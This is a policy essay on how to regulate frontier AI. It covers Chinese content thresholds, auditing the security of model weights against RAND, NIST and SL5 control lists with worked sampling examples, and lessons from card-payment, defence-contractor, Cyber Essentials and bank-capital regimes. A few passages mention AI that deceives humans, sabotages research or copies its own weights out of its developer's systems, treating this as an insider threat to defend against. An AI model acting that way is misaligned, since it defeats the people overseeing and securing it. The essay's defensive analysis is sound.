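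The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so it does not measure what users receive after providers apply their filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025 with 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They found separate filters that blocked users' questions, the models' answers or search results. The services blocked questions very consistently but answers much less so, and some sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before withdrawing it.

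### Censorship, catastrophic risk and later additions

Much of the test's effect is political control. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) reports a study in which Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. The Chinese models refused political questions or distorted their answers far more often than the Western ones. The authorities can also remove content after launch, and they took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated material in one three-month period, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

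A government could use question banks and paired refusal marks to test models on weapons or cyberattacks, so opposing this censorship is no reason to reject numerical tests. Some of the scheme's faults may also come from its aim, since "harming the national image" is vague. Specialists would probably agree more often on whether an answer contains working instructions for making a toxin.

The 90% mark would have to change, though. A model that gives one harmful answer in ten may be tolerable if the harm is an insult, but not if it is a recipe for a weapon. A sample of 1,000 is also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if every answer were safe, a regulator could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

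The current 2025 standard hardly addresses catastrophic risk. None of its 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The earlier TC260-003 told providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test or number. The 2025 standard dropped that clause. Providers also used to have to act against users who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, but now each provider sets its own limit.

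*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes continuing work on broader risks in a national AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities updated in September 2025, and in a January 2025 draft plan for further safety standards. The paper treats GB/T 45654's thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. Regulators are certainly willing to set numerical thresholds, but these measure how a model answers questions, which is weak evidence of what it could help someone do.

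The main addition to China's AI rules in 2026 concerned companionship. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of those rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists new measures on services that imitate human interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China classed one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 as this kind of service.

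## Auditing the security of model weights against a list of controls

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An auditor of weight security can use a control standard, a published list of specific security measures, to determine which facts to check, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether a second person approved each copy. The auditor can rely more on facts than a regulator that tests a model's answers, as China's does, because someone has to judge each answer.

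### Why security seems ready for fixed rules

Companies and governments have protected valuable files for decades, and many firms already specialize in auditing that protection. Toner and Fist considered security requirements among the closest to being ready for legislation.

Schuett and colleagues were more cautious and put security only in the middle of their range from general to specific rules. They would make a rule more specific when people understand the risk, when a behaviour clearly reduces it, when legal certainty matters, and when companies' interests differ from the public's. Theft is a well-understood risk. A developer also has its own reasons to guard a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, though it would not bear all the harm if a thief used the model to attack a hospital. It is harder to know which behaviour reduces the risk. Security measures are complex,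 and their value depends on how a company implements them. In 2024, researchers were also unsure which attacks specific to AI would work. Even so, Schuett and colleagues thought regulators and standards bodies could write effective requirements with help from national-security experts, some of whose knowledge is classified.

### RAND's five security levels

They pointed to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, as a sign that experts could already be fairly specific. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting unreported software flaws. It then defined five security levels, each matched to a more capable kind of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

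| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a log of who accessed the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; outside penetration testing |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Several people approve each full copy; at most 20 people can make copies |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
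| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND's "level 3" can refer to either an outcome or a list of measures. RAND defines the level as a system that can "likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders, then lists the minimum measures it estimates such a system needs. Only the list can serve as a bright-line rule, because an auditor can check whether a company has the measures but has to guess whether they would stop those attackers. RAND also says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a legislature required only "RAND level 3", companies and auditors would be left to argue over whether that meant the outcome or the list.

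Some items on the list are nearly ready to become law. At level 3, for example, a company must install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. Other numbers need more work. RAND suggests letting researchers run their own code on the weights if the total output stays below, for instance, 1% of the weights' size per year. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have an output quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out

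50 × 1 GB × 12 = 600 GB a year

which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND warns that a thief might need only a compressed version with four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy is 250 gigabytes, and all 50 accounts together could remove it in five months. An auditor could confirm that every researcher had stayed within the quota while the company missed the 1% target by a factor of 60.

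The level 3 list would also be hard on small developers. It calls for a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. A laboratory with 2,000 employees would need 100 security staff, but a start-up with 40 employees would need 24, more than half the company. A law could reduce this burden by applying the list only to models above a stated level of danger.

### Standards from NIST, the EU and the SL5 Task Force

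The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two general lists that an auditor could use. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and optional enhancements, and an organisation selects the ones it needs. SP 800-171 has about 100 requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND includes the measures in SP 800-171, or their equivalent, in level 3.

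NIST wrote neither list for AI, so it is now preparing "overlays", which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, including one for AI developers. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As of 20 October 2026, the project page offered only an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI. NIST invited comments on that outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), until 13 February 2026, ahead of a first public draft. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

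The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has started with level 5, the top of RAND's scale. It wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and special chips. The draft would put the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, where only tested and signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow a theft even if every other defence failed.

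The draft is an overlay too, and it has a weakness that any law based on SP 800-53 would share. NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions, but leaves a blank where the organisation lists them. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to emphasise operations on the weights and the keys that protect them, but leave the final choice to each company. As long as companies write the list themselves, the control resembles California's duty to follow a self-written safety framework, because a company can comply easily by keeping its list short. A regulator could turn the control into a bright-line rule by specifying the actions itself.

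The European Union sets a general goal and lists measures for meeting it. Its AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Under the voluntary code of practice, a developer names the attackers its security should stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code lists measures such as a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This helps keep the rules from becoming outdated, but an auditor who finds a measure missing must then judge whether the substitute is good enough. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

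### What developers say they meet

Developers' claims about security differ widely. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights of Claude Opus 4, but it did not claim that they would stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend stronger security as models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), other developers have made no public security commitments.

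Promises are also hard to measure. One developer based its plans on RAND's report and promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer zero for quantitative security thresholds because it had set none.

Independent ratings have come out only through the press. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below RAND's level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That rating broadly fits Anthropic's claim to resist non-state attackers. But if the law required level 3, the reported rating wouldn't show whether either company complied. An auditor would have to say which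 measures were missing.

### The audit from scope to report

The auditor first sets the scope by finding every place that holds the weights. These include training clusters, research servers, the data centres that serve users, backups, and any customer's premises where the model runs. The company's inventory is a starting point, but the auditor should also search for copies missing from it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. One forgotten copy on a laptop can undo the protection of a guarded data centre. The scope should also state whether compressed, fine-tuned and half-trained versions count.

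Even a thorough search of this kind leaves out trade secrets about how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company cannot isolate them the way it can isolate a file. A company could pass an audit limited to weights even if its best training method had just leaked.

The next step is to choose a standard. If the law names a list of controls and its version, every developer faces the same test, whereas a developer that chooses its own list will be tempted to pick one it already meets. The auditor and the developer then map each control to the systems it applies to and the person responsible for it. For example, a rule that weights must stay encrypted might apply to a dozen storage systems run by four teams. Mapping often exposes problems before any testing starts, because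 a control with no system or owner probably exists only in a policy document.

Auditors can collect evidence using the three methods in NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A: examining documents, settings and logs; interviewing the people who run the systems; and testing the controls. Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. A log can be incomplete, an engineer may describe the official procedure instead of the real one, and a test shows only how the system behaved that day. Auditors check a random sample of events that happen thousands of times, and every event that is rare and dangerous.

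A penetration test then looks for routes that the list does not cover. At level 3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and an employee's login details so it can imitate an insider. Such tests do find flaws. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme. But a clean result shows only that one team failed to get in with the time and money it had. A rule can require a test and specify who runs it, but a regulator should be wary of treating a clean result as a pass.

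The auditor must use judgement to grade each finding by what an attacker could do with it. A regulator can reduce disputes by fixing some grades in advance, for instance by treating any route that lets one person copy the full weights as critical. It can also set a repair deadline for each grade, and a missed deadline is as easy to prove as a late incident report. The deadline might be seven days for a critical finding and 90 for a minor one, with a retest afterwards.

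Finally, the auditor reports to both the company and the regulator. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that compliance depends on enforcement and capable institutions as well as clear requirements and checks. The American state acts offer little of this for model weights so far, since they hold companies to their own frameworks rather than to a list of controls.

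### One control in full: approval for copying weights

RAND's level 3 requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. A regulator could write the rule as follows:

*Nobody may make a full copy of a covered model's weights until two authorised people, other than the person asking, have approved that copy and its destination. One of the two must be the chief information security officer or a named deputy. The system must refuse any other copy and must record every request, approval and copy.*

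The auditor would check it in four ways.

| Evidence | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the storage system's settings | The system will not copy without two valid approvals | A policy asks for two approvals, but the system does not check |
| Examine the record of every copy | Both approvals came first and match the model and destination | An approval came after the copy, or the person asking was also an approver |
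| Interview engineers and approvers | Approvers can explain why they allowed a recent copy | Engineers describe an administrator account that skips approval |
| Test with a dummy file | A copy with one approval fails and sets off an alert | The copy succeeds through a backup tool or another route |

Suppose a developer's approval register shows 38 copies of the weights in the past three months, all with two approvals. An auditor who checks only the register will pass the control. A careful auditor also builds a separate list from storage, backup and network records, and finds 41 copies. Two of the extra three are automatic backups, and a researcher made the third by loading the weights onto a server to debug the model. This failure is realistic because, as RAND notes, popular debugging and interpretability tools often need full access to the weights.

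The researcher's copy is a clear breach, even if the researcher meant no harm and nobody stole anything. The auditor would grade it critical because one person was able to copy the model. The company would have to delete the copy, block the route used to make it and pass a retest. The backups were also made without approval, so they are breaches under the rule as written. If the regulator wants to allow routine backups, it should add an exception with conditions on where they go, so that auditors don't each invent their own.

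### What 60 clean samples establish

The 41 copies are few enough to check one by one. Ordinary access to the weights is more frequent. Suppose the same developer recorded 2,400 access events in the quarter, such as a researcher starting an experiment on the model. The auditor checks 60 of them at random and finds that in every case the user had permission and went through an approved interface.

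If a share p of all events broke the rule, the chance of finding no exception in n randomly chosen events would be about

(1 − p)^n

For an exception rate of 5% and a sample of 60, this is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

If the true exception rate were 5% or more, a sample of 60 events would have no exceptions less than 5% of the time. After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. One exception among the 60 would raise that upper limit to about 7.7%, and the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than one exception to bring it back below 5%.

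This is a useful check on whether staff generally follow the procedure, but it gives little protection against theft. A rate of 5% would mean 120 improper events in the quarter, and a thief may need only one. If only one of the 2,400 events is improper, a random sample of 60 will miss it 97.5% of the time. To show by the same method that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean events, more than the developer recorded. A better approach is to have software compare every event with the list of permissions and to use the sample to check that the software works.

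The calculation also assumes that the log is complete. A sample will miss any activity that an intruder keeps out of the log or an administrator edits out of it. For this reason, the auditor compares the log with records from other systems, and RAND's level 4 has hardware that prevents anyone from altering the log.

### Who audits, and who sees the findings

A company that hires and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. Even under Illinois's independence rules, an auditor may want to be hired again next year. Thiergart and colleagues' draft, which adapts the US government's rules for secure rooms, gives the company even more control by making its own chief security officer or site security manager the authority that accredits them. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. Their experience probably made it more practical, but a government that adopted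 it would have to put someone outside the company in charge of accreditation.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who are there all year would see more than a visiting auditor, and it would be harder for a company to mislead them by following the controls only during an audit. But they might come to share the company's view of what is reasonable. A regulator could reduce that risk by rotating them between companies, as long as they did not carry one developer's secrets to another.

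Qualified people are scarce. RAND wants a level 3 developer's own security team to include someone with hands-on experience of attackers at the level of capable states, and an auditor needs similar knowledge to judge that team's work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies are recruiting from the same small group. Much of what governments know about state attackers is classified, so some auditors would need security clearances. Spies would also have good reason to target auditors, who would know the weaknesses of several laboratories. Licensing could set minimum qualifications for auditors.

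Nobody can safely publish a full audit report, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help someone steal the model weights. But secrecy weakens one of the main arguments for bright-line rules, that outsiders can see whether officials treat companies equally. A regulator could publish the number of critical findings at each company and how many were past their deadline, without describing them. Journalists could then ask why one company was fined and another was not. At present the public depends on leaks such as the one to the Financial Times.

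### Controls on paper, insiders and state attackers

A company can satisfy a weak auditor with controls that exist only on paper. A policy may require two approvals while an administrator can skip them with a "force" option, or the company may show the auditor a well-protected system and do its real work on another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends hiring independent teams to try to deceive the audit, by faking the electronic proof that a system is secure or by hiding a system from the auditor. Testing controls partly addresses the worry about persuasive documents. A developer can still mislead the auditor, but only by falsifying a working system, which is harder than writing a convincing argument and easier to prosecute.

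Insiders are harder to stop because they already have authorised access. Requiring two approvals stops a lone thief but not two who work together. If any two of 20 authorised people can approve a copy, there are 190 pairs who could collude. If one of the two must be the chief information security officer, only 19 pairs remain, though that officer and any deputies become obvious targets for bribery or blackmail. An outsider who takes over two employees' computers can also supply both approvals. RAND's level 4 therefore adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before changes to the code that controls access to the weights, to give other staff time to notice and object.

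RAND's limits apply to people, but a developer may now let a model run experiments with an employee's permissions, so a company could obey the limits while hundreds of AI agents had access. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specifically for it. A rule that lets 20 people copy the weights should also state that an agent cannot be one of the two approvers and that its access counts towards the limit.

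Fixed lists are least reliable against states. Thiergart and colleagues consider an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of what is public. They are unsure whether private background checks can be enough against such an opponent, and they find that current AI chips lack some of the protections that level 5 would require. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and differed over details of level 3. They disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

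The record of known thefts does little to settle the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leaked leading model. But RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so thefts may have gone unnoticed.

Lawmakers could therefore now write a detailed list with much confidence only up to Level 3, and even there they would have to correct some of RAND's numbers. To protect weights against attacks by states, they would have to combine the measures experts agree on with a goal-based duty and direct help from intelligence agencies. Amodei proposes a similar mixture, with mandatory security standards and regular penetration tests for developers, and joint work with government against the most capable attackers.

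## What security audits of card processors and defence contractors have shown

Card companies and the US Department of Defense have each required many firms to follow a fixed list of security controls. Their experience shows how well such lists work once inspectors, consultants and company accountants are involved.

### Card data and the yearly certificate

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has 12 main requirements for businesses that handle card data, including tracking and monitoring who has access to it. The card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council to write the standard, and they enforce it through the banks that process merchants' payments. The council describes itself as "not involved with the enforcement of compliance" in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. A large merchant usually hires and pays a qualified assessor to check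 its compliance every year, while most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Like other auditors paid by their clients, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, and it may also sell the merchant other services. The American telecoms company Verizon, for example, advertises both consulting and assessments in its *2024 Payment Security Report Key Insights* (2024).

Verizon also publishes the best-known figures on compliance. Its assessors record how many companies have every control in place at an interim check, before the companies fix any gaps and renew their certificates. The table combines figures from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), Violino (2015), Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018) and Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

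| Year of assessments | Companies with every control in place |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.4% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

Even in the best of these years, almost half the companies had at least one control missing. Violino describes the 2015 report's sample as large multinational firms, which can afford compliance staff. The companies in the sample changed from year to year, so small differences between years mean little.

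Full compliance is a harsh measure, because a single lapse is enough to fail. If a company keeps up each of the 12 requirements with probability q, and lapses are independent, the chance that it keeps up all of them is

q^12

A full-compliance rate of 55.4% corresponds to a q of about 95%, and a rate of 27.9% to a q of about 90%. A fairly small drop in the reliability of each requirement can therefore halve the share of companies that pass. Lapses probably cluster in badly run companies, in which case the true averages are lower than 95% and 90%.

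Longer lists make the problem worse. A company that met each of 110 requirements 99% of the time would meet all of them at once only about a third of the time. A regulator that treated every lapse as a violation would find most firms in breach and would have to choose which to punish. A long list of bright-line rules can therefore restore the discretion that each rule was meant to remove. Grading lapses in advance, as an auditor of model weights might, would reduce this problem.

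### The Target breach

The American retailer Target passed its PCI assessment in September 2013. In November and December, thieves broke into its network and moved customers' data to a server in Eastern Europe, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts Target's reported costs at $248 million.

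A breach so soon after a certificate may be the fault of the rules, if the standard did not cover the route the thieves used, or of the checking, if the assessor missed a flaw or Target let a control lapse after the visit. Senate staff concluded that Target had missed opportunities to prevent the theft, and Target's employees appear to have ignored automated warnings during the attack. A yearly visit is unlikely to catch that kind of failure. As Verizon wrote in 2015, in a passage quoted by Digital Transactions, a certificate proves only that a company "was able to demonstrate compliance at that moment", and only for the systems the assessor sampled.

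Verizon also found that 8.4% of companies with a confirmed card breach were meeting the monitoring requirement at the time, according to eWeek. This suggests that monitoring matters, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators search harder for faults after a breach than assessors do before one. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate among similar companies that were not breached.

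An AI developer's certificate for weight security would become outdated in the same way, perhaps faster, because research staff set up new servers and tools all the time. A regulator could require the developer to send automatic records from the systems that control access to the weights, and use the yearly audit to check those records.

### Scoring defence contractors

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 private companies. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the department has required these companies since 2016 to meet 110 security requirements from NIST's SP 800-171.

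The department turns compliance into a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on how serious the gap is. All the possible deductions add up to 313, so a company that meets none of the requirements scores

110 − 313 = −203

The department learns more from weighted scores than it would from a simple count, but firms with very different problems can still get the same score. A company that lacks one five-point control scores 105, and so does a company that lacks five one-point controls.

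For years, most contractors assessed their own compliance. The main deterrent was the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from firms that knowingly bill it under false pretences. A 2019 audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General found that contractors were not consistently implementing the security requirements.

In June 2026 LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed for two contracts while failing to meet their security requirements. Government assessors had given it a score of −170, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline kept by a compliance software company. That means it had lost 280 of the 313 points it could lose. The alleged failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025. The case shows how long a company can go without most of its required controls when nobody outside checks,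 though a single case that prosecutors chose to pursue is not evidence about the average contractor.

The most candid evidence comes from Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits outside assessors for the department, which had to follow the requirements itself. It admitted that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" compared with the outside assessments that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a gap to their managers may be reporting their own poor performance. Cyber AB has a motive to disparage self-assessment because it exists to support outside assessment, but the admission is embarrassing, and the explanation would apply equally well to a security team at an AI company.

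Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors questioned their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, described a similar gap in two surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, both of which sell security services to contractors.

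All this evidence points the same way, but it doesn't establish how large the gap usually is. The department could find out by sending assessors to a random sample of contractors and comparing the assessors' scores with the contractors' own. That would be far cheaper than certifying everyone, and the chance of a visit might make the other contractors more honest.

### The suspension of outside assessment

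The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify contractors' claims, and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about cost. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements, which companies check themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and a company that holds defence-related information must pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government assessors check. Companies must also affirm every year that they still comply. A company with minor gaps can receive a conditional pass, but must close them within 180 days, according to the programme page of the department's chief information officer.

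The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessment was due to become a widespread condition of new contracts a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) gives the official reasons as prohibitive costs, especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors.

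Assessors were in fact in short supply. The number of Level 2 certificates held by contractors rose from 1,074 at the end of March 2026 to about 2,000 by mid-August, a rate of roughly 2,500 a year. If only 40,000 of the 200,000 companies needed a certificate every three years, assessors would have to complete more than 13,000 assessments a year, over five times that rate. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. Cyber AB expected capacity to catch up with demand by the end of 2028.

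The cost of outside checking is hard to separate from the cost of security itself. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites estimates from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that promotes small business and praised the suspension. The agency puts the cost at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. On those figures, almost two-thirds of the cost would remain even if every company assessed itself. Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the assessment firms are also small businesses and have met the same 110 requirements.

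Some of the expense came from uncertainty about when the rules applied. Contractors often could not tell which of their files counted as controlled unclassified information, because officials marked it inconsistently. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy called this small firms' "most frequently cited concern", according to Secureframe. A small company could read 110 specific requirements and still not know whether it had to follow them. AI start-ups mostly avoid this problem under rules that use compute thresholds.

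The list of controls also did not eliminate persuasive documents. Cyber AB complained that it had written policies and risk assessments to match the wording assessors looked for, with little benefit to its security. It thought multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, did more than any other control. An assessor can check a login rule by trying to log in, but checking a rule that requires a risk assessment still means judging a written argument.

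The department still requires contractors to meet the 110 requirements, and government assessors still check some of them. By September 2026, it had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted a system less focused on assessments at a single point in time. A task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Some large contractors may keep demanding certificates from their suppliers in the meantime. L3Harris Missile Solutions, for example, had set its own deadline of 30 July.

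The suspension is a serious warning about cost and capacity, but the department did not argue that outside assessors were inaccurate or that self-scores were as good. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers to check. Cyber AB considers it infeasible for government staff to inspect the whole defence industry, but a modest team could visit eight AI developers several times a year. The government would still have to hire that team before the duty took effect.

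### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is the strongest evidence that a short list of simple controls works. It covers five areas, including firewalls, software updates and control over who can log in. According to an evaluation for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the basic certificate relies on a verified self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus also requires independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems.

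In a 2024 speech, published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme worked. An earlier figure was 80%, which CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) traces to the national cyber agency's 2023 review.

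Insurance claims are better evidence than surveys because they record money that companies asked for after something went wrong. But certification is voluntary, and The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counted just over 31,000 certificates among more than five million eligible organisations. A company that volunteers probably has more careful managers and better technical staff, so it might have made fewer claims even without certification. Many certificates also come with free insurance, and a small firm with a small bundled policy may claim less often than one that chose to buy a large policy.

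It is possible to estimate how much selection would matter. Certified organisations make claims at 8% of the rate of the others. Let r be the rate at which they would have claimed without the controls, again as a share of the others' rate. The reduction due to the controls is then

1 − 0.08 / r

If certified organisations would have claimed half as often as others even without the controls, the controls still prevent 84% of claims. If they would have claimed a fifth as often, the reduction is 60%. Selection could explain the whole 92% difference only if certified organisations were already more than 12 times less likely to claim. It seems implausible that careful management alone would produce a gap that large, although differences in insurance cover could account for some of it. The controls probably prevent a good share of ordinary incidents, but 92% is likely an overestimate.

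The government also reported fewer incidents involving suppliers at organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate. Because the customer imposes the requirement, this comparison reduces the bias from suppliers choosing whether to certify, but those customers may also be more careful in other ways. Insurers could provide a better test by following the same companies before and after certification. They could also compare claims from companies certified at the basic and Plus levels to help show what independent testing adds.

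### Common criminals and states

*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the scheme as protection against the most common attacks. Criminals who send the same malicious email to thousands of companies will mostly rob those with weak defences. A company that keeps its software updated and has good login controls often escapes because others are easier to rob. Insurance data are a good measure of this benefit.

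The benefit shrinks when an attacker wants something only one company has. A state that wants a particular model's weights can't get them by breaking into a less careful business, so it will keep trying. Insurance claims are also a poor guide to espionage, because a victim that never notices the theft makes no claim. Even a perfect record under Cyber Essentials would therefore be weak evidence that an AI developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

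The American requirements also distinguish routine controls from measures meant to stop states. RAND ranks the SP 800-171 measures below the levels it designed to stop leading state groups. The 24 additional requirements in CMMC Level 3 come from a NIST list written for "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers, often working for states, who stay in a network for a long time. The department wanted its own assessors to check those controls, so the shortage of private assessors was no reason to drop the Level 3 certification. The July suspension nevertheless required contracting officers to remove it from contracts along with the ordinary kind. An AI regulator that had to economise could let developers score themselves on routine controls and reserve its inspectors for the measures meant to stop states, where a false score would do the most damage.

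## Bank capital: the banks' own models against a simple ratio

Defence contractors that scored their own security had a reason to be generous, but nobody has measured how generous they were on average. Large banks have also assessed themselves since the 2000s, using their own risk models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold, but here researchers have compared the models' estimates with what borrowers later did. Bank capital is therefore the best-measured test of whether firms that know more than their regulator can win lighter requirements.

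### What capital is for

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank lends 1,000, of which 970 is borrowed and 30 is capital. The shareholders bear any losses up to 30. If borrowers fail to repay 40, the bank is 10 short of what it owes its own lenders, and the government may have to step in.

Governments set a minimum for bank capital because shareholders usually want a bank to have less than is safe. A yearly profit of 5 is a return of 17% on capital of 30, but 31% on capital of 16. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout strengthen this preference, because other people bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

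The simplest minimum is a leverage ratio, which requires capital equal to a fixed share of everything the bank owns. The alternative is to give each asset a risk weight and require capital equal to a share of the weighted total:

capital required = 8% × (sum of each asset × its risk weight)

Under an 8% capital requirement, a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50% needs 4 of capital. The main dispute in bank regulation since the 1980s has been over who sets the weights.

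### From five weights to thousands of estimates

Before 1988 each country had its own rules, and some used a leverage ratio, according to *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, a 2013 speech by Andrew Haldane, then a senior Bank of England official. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed the first international standard, now known as Basel I. It had five fixed risk weights, from 0 to 100%. Haldane and Madouros (2012) note in *The dog and the frisbee* that the agreement was 30 pages long and a bank could do the calculation with pen and paper.

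The weights were crude. A bank needed 8 of capital for a company loan of 100, whether the borrower was a stable utility or a firm close to failure. The weaker firm paid more interest, so banks had a reason to lend to it. Haldane's 2013 speech describes how banks also moved risk into categories with lower weights.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this. A bank could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula written by regulators turned the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose after a default. A supervisor had to approve each model first. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and then validate it annually. Regulators set the formula so that requirements would be slightly lower on average, to compensate banks for the cost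 of building the models. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from individual banks (BIS 2014, a speech from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee).

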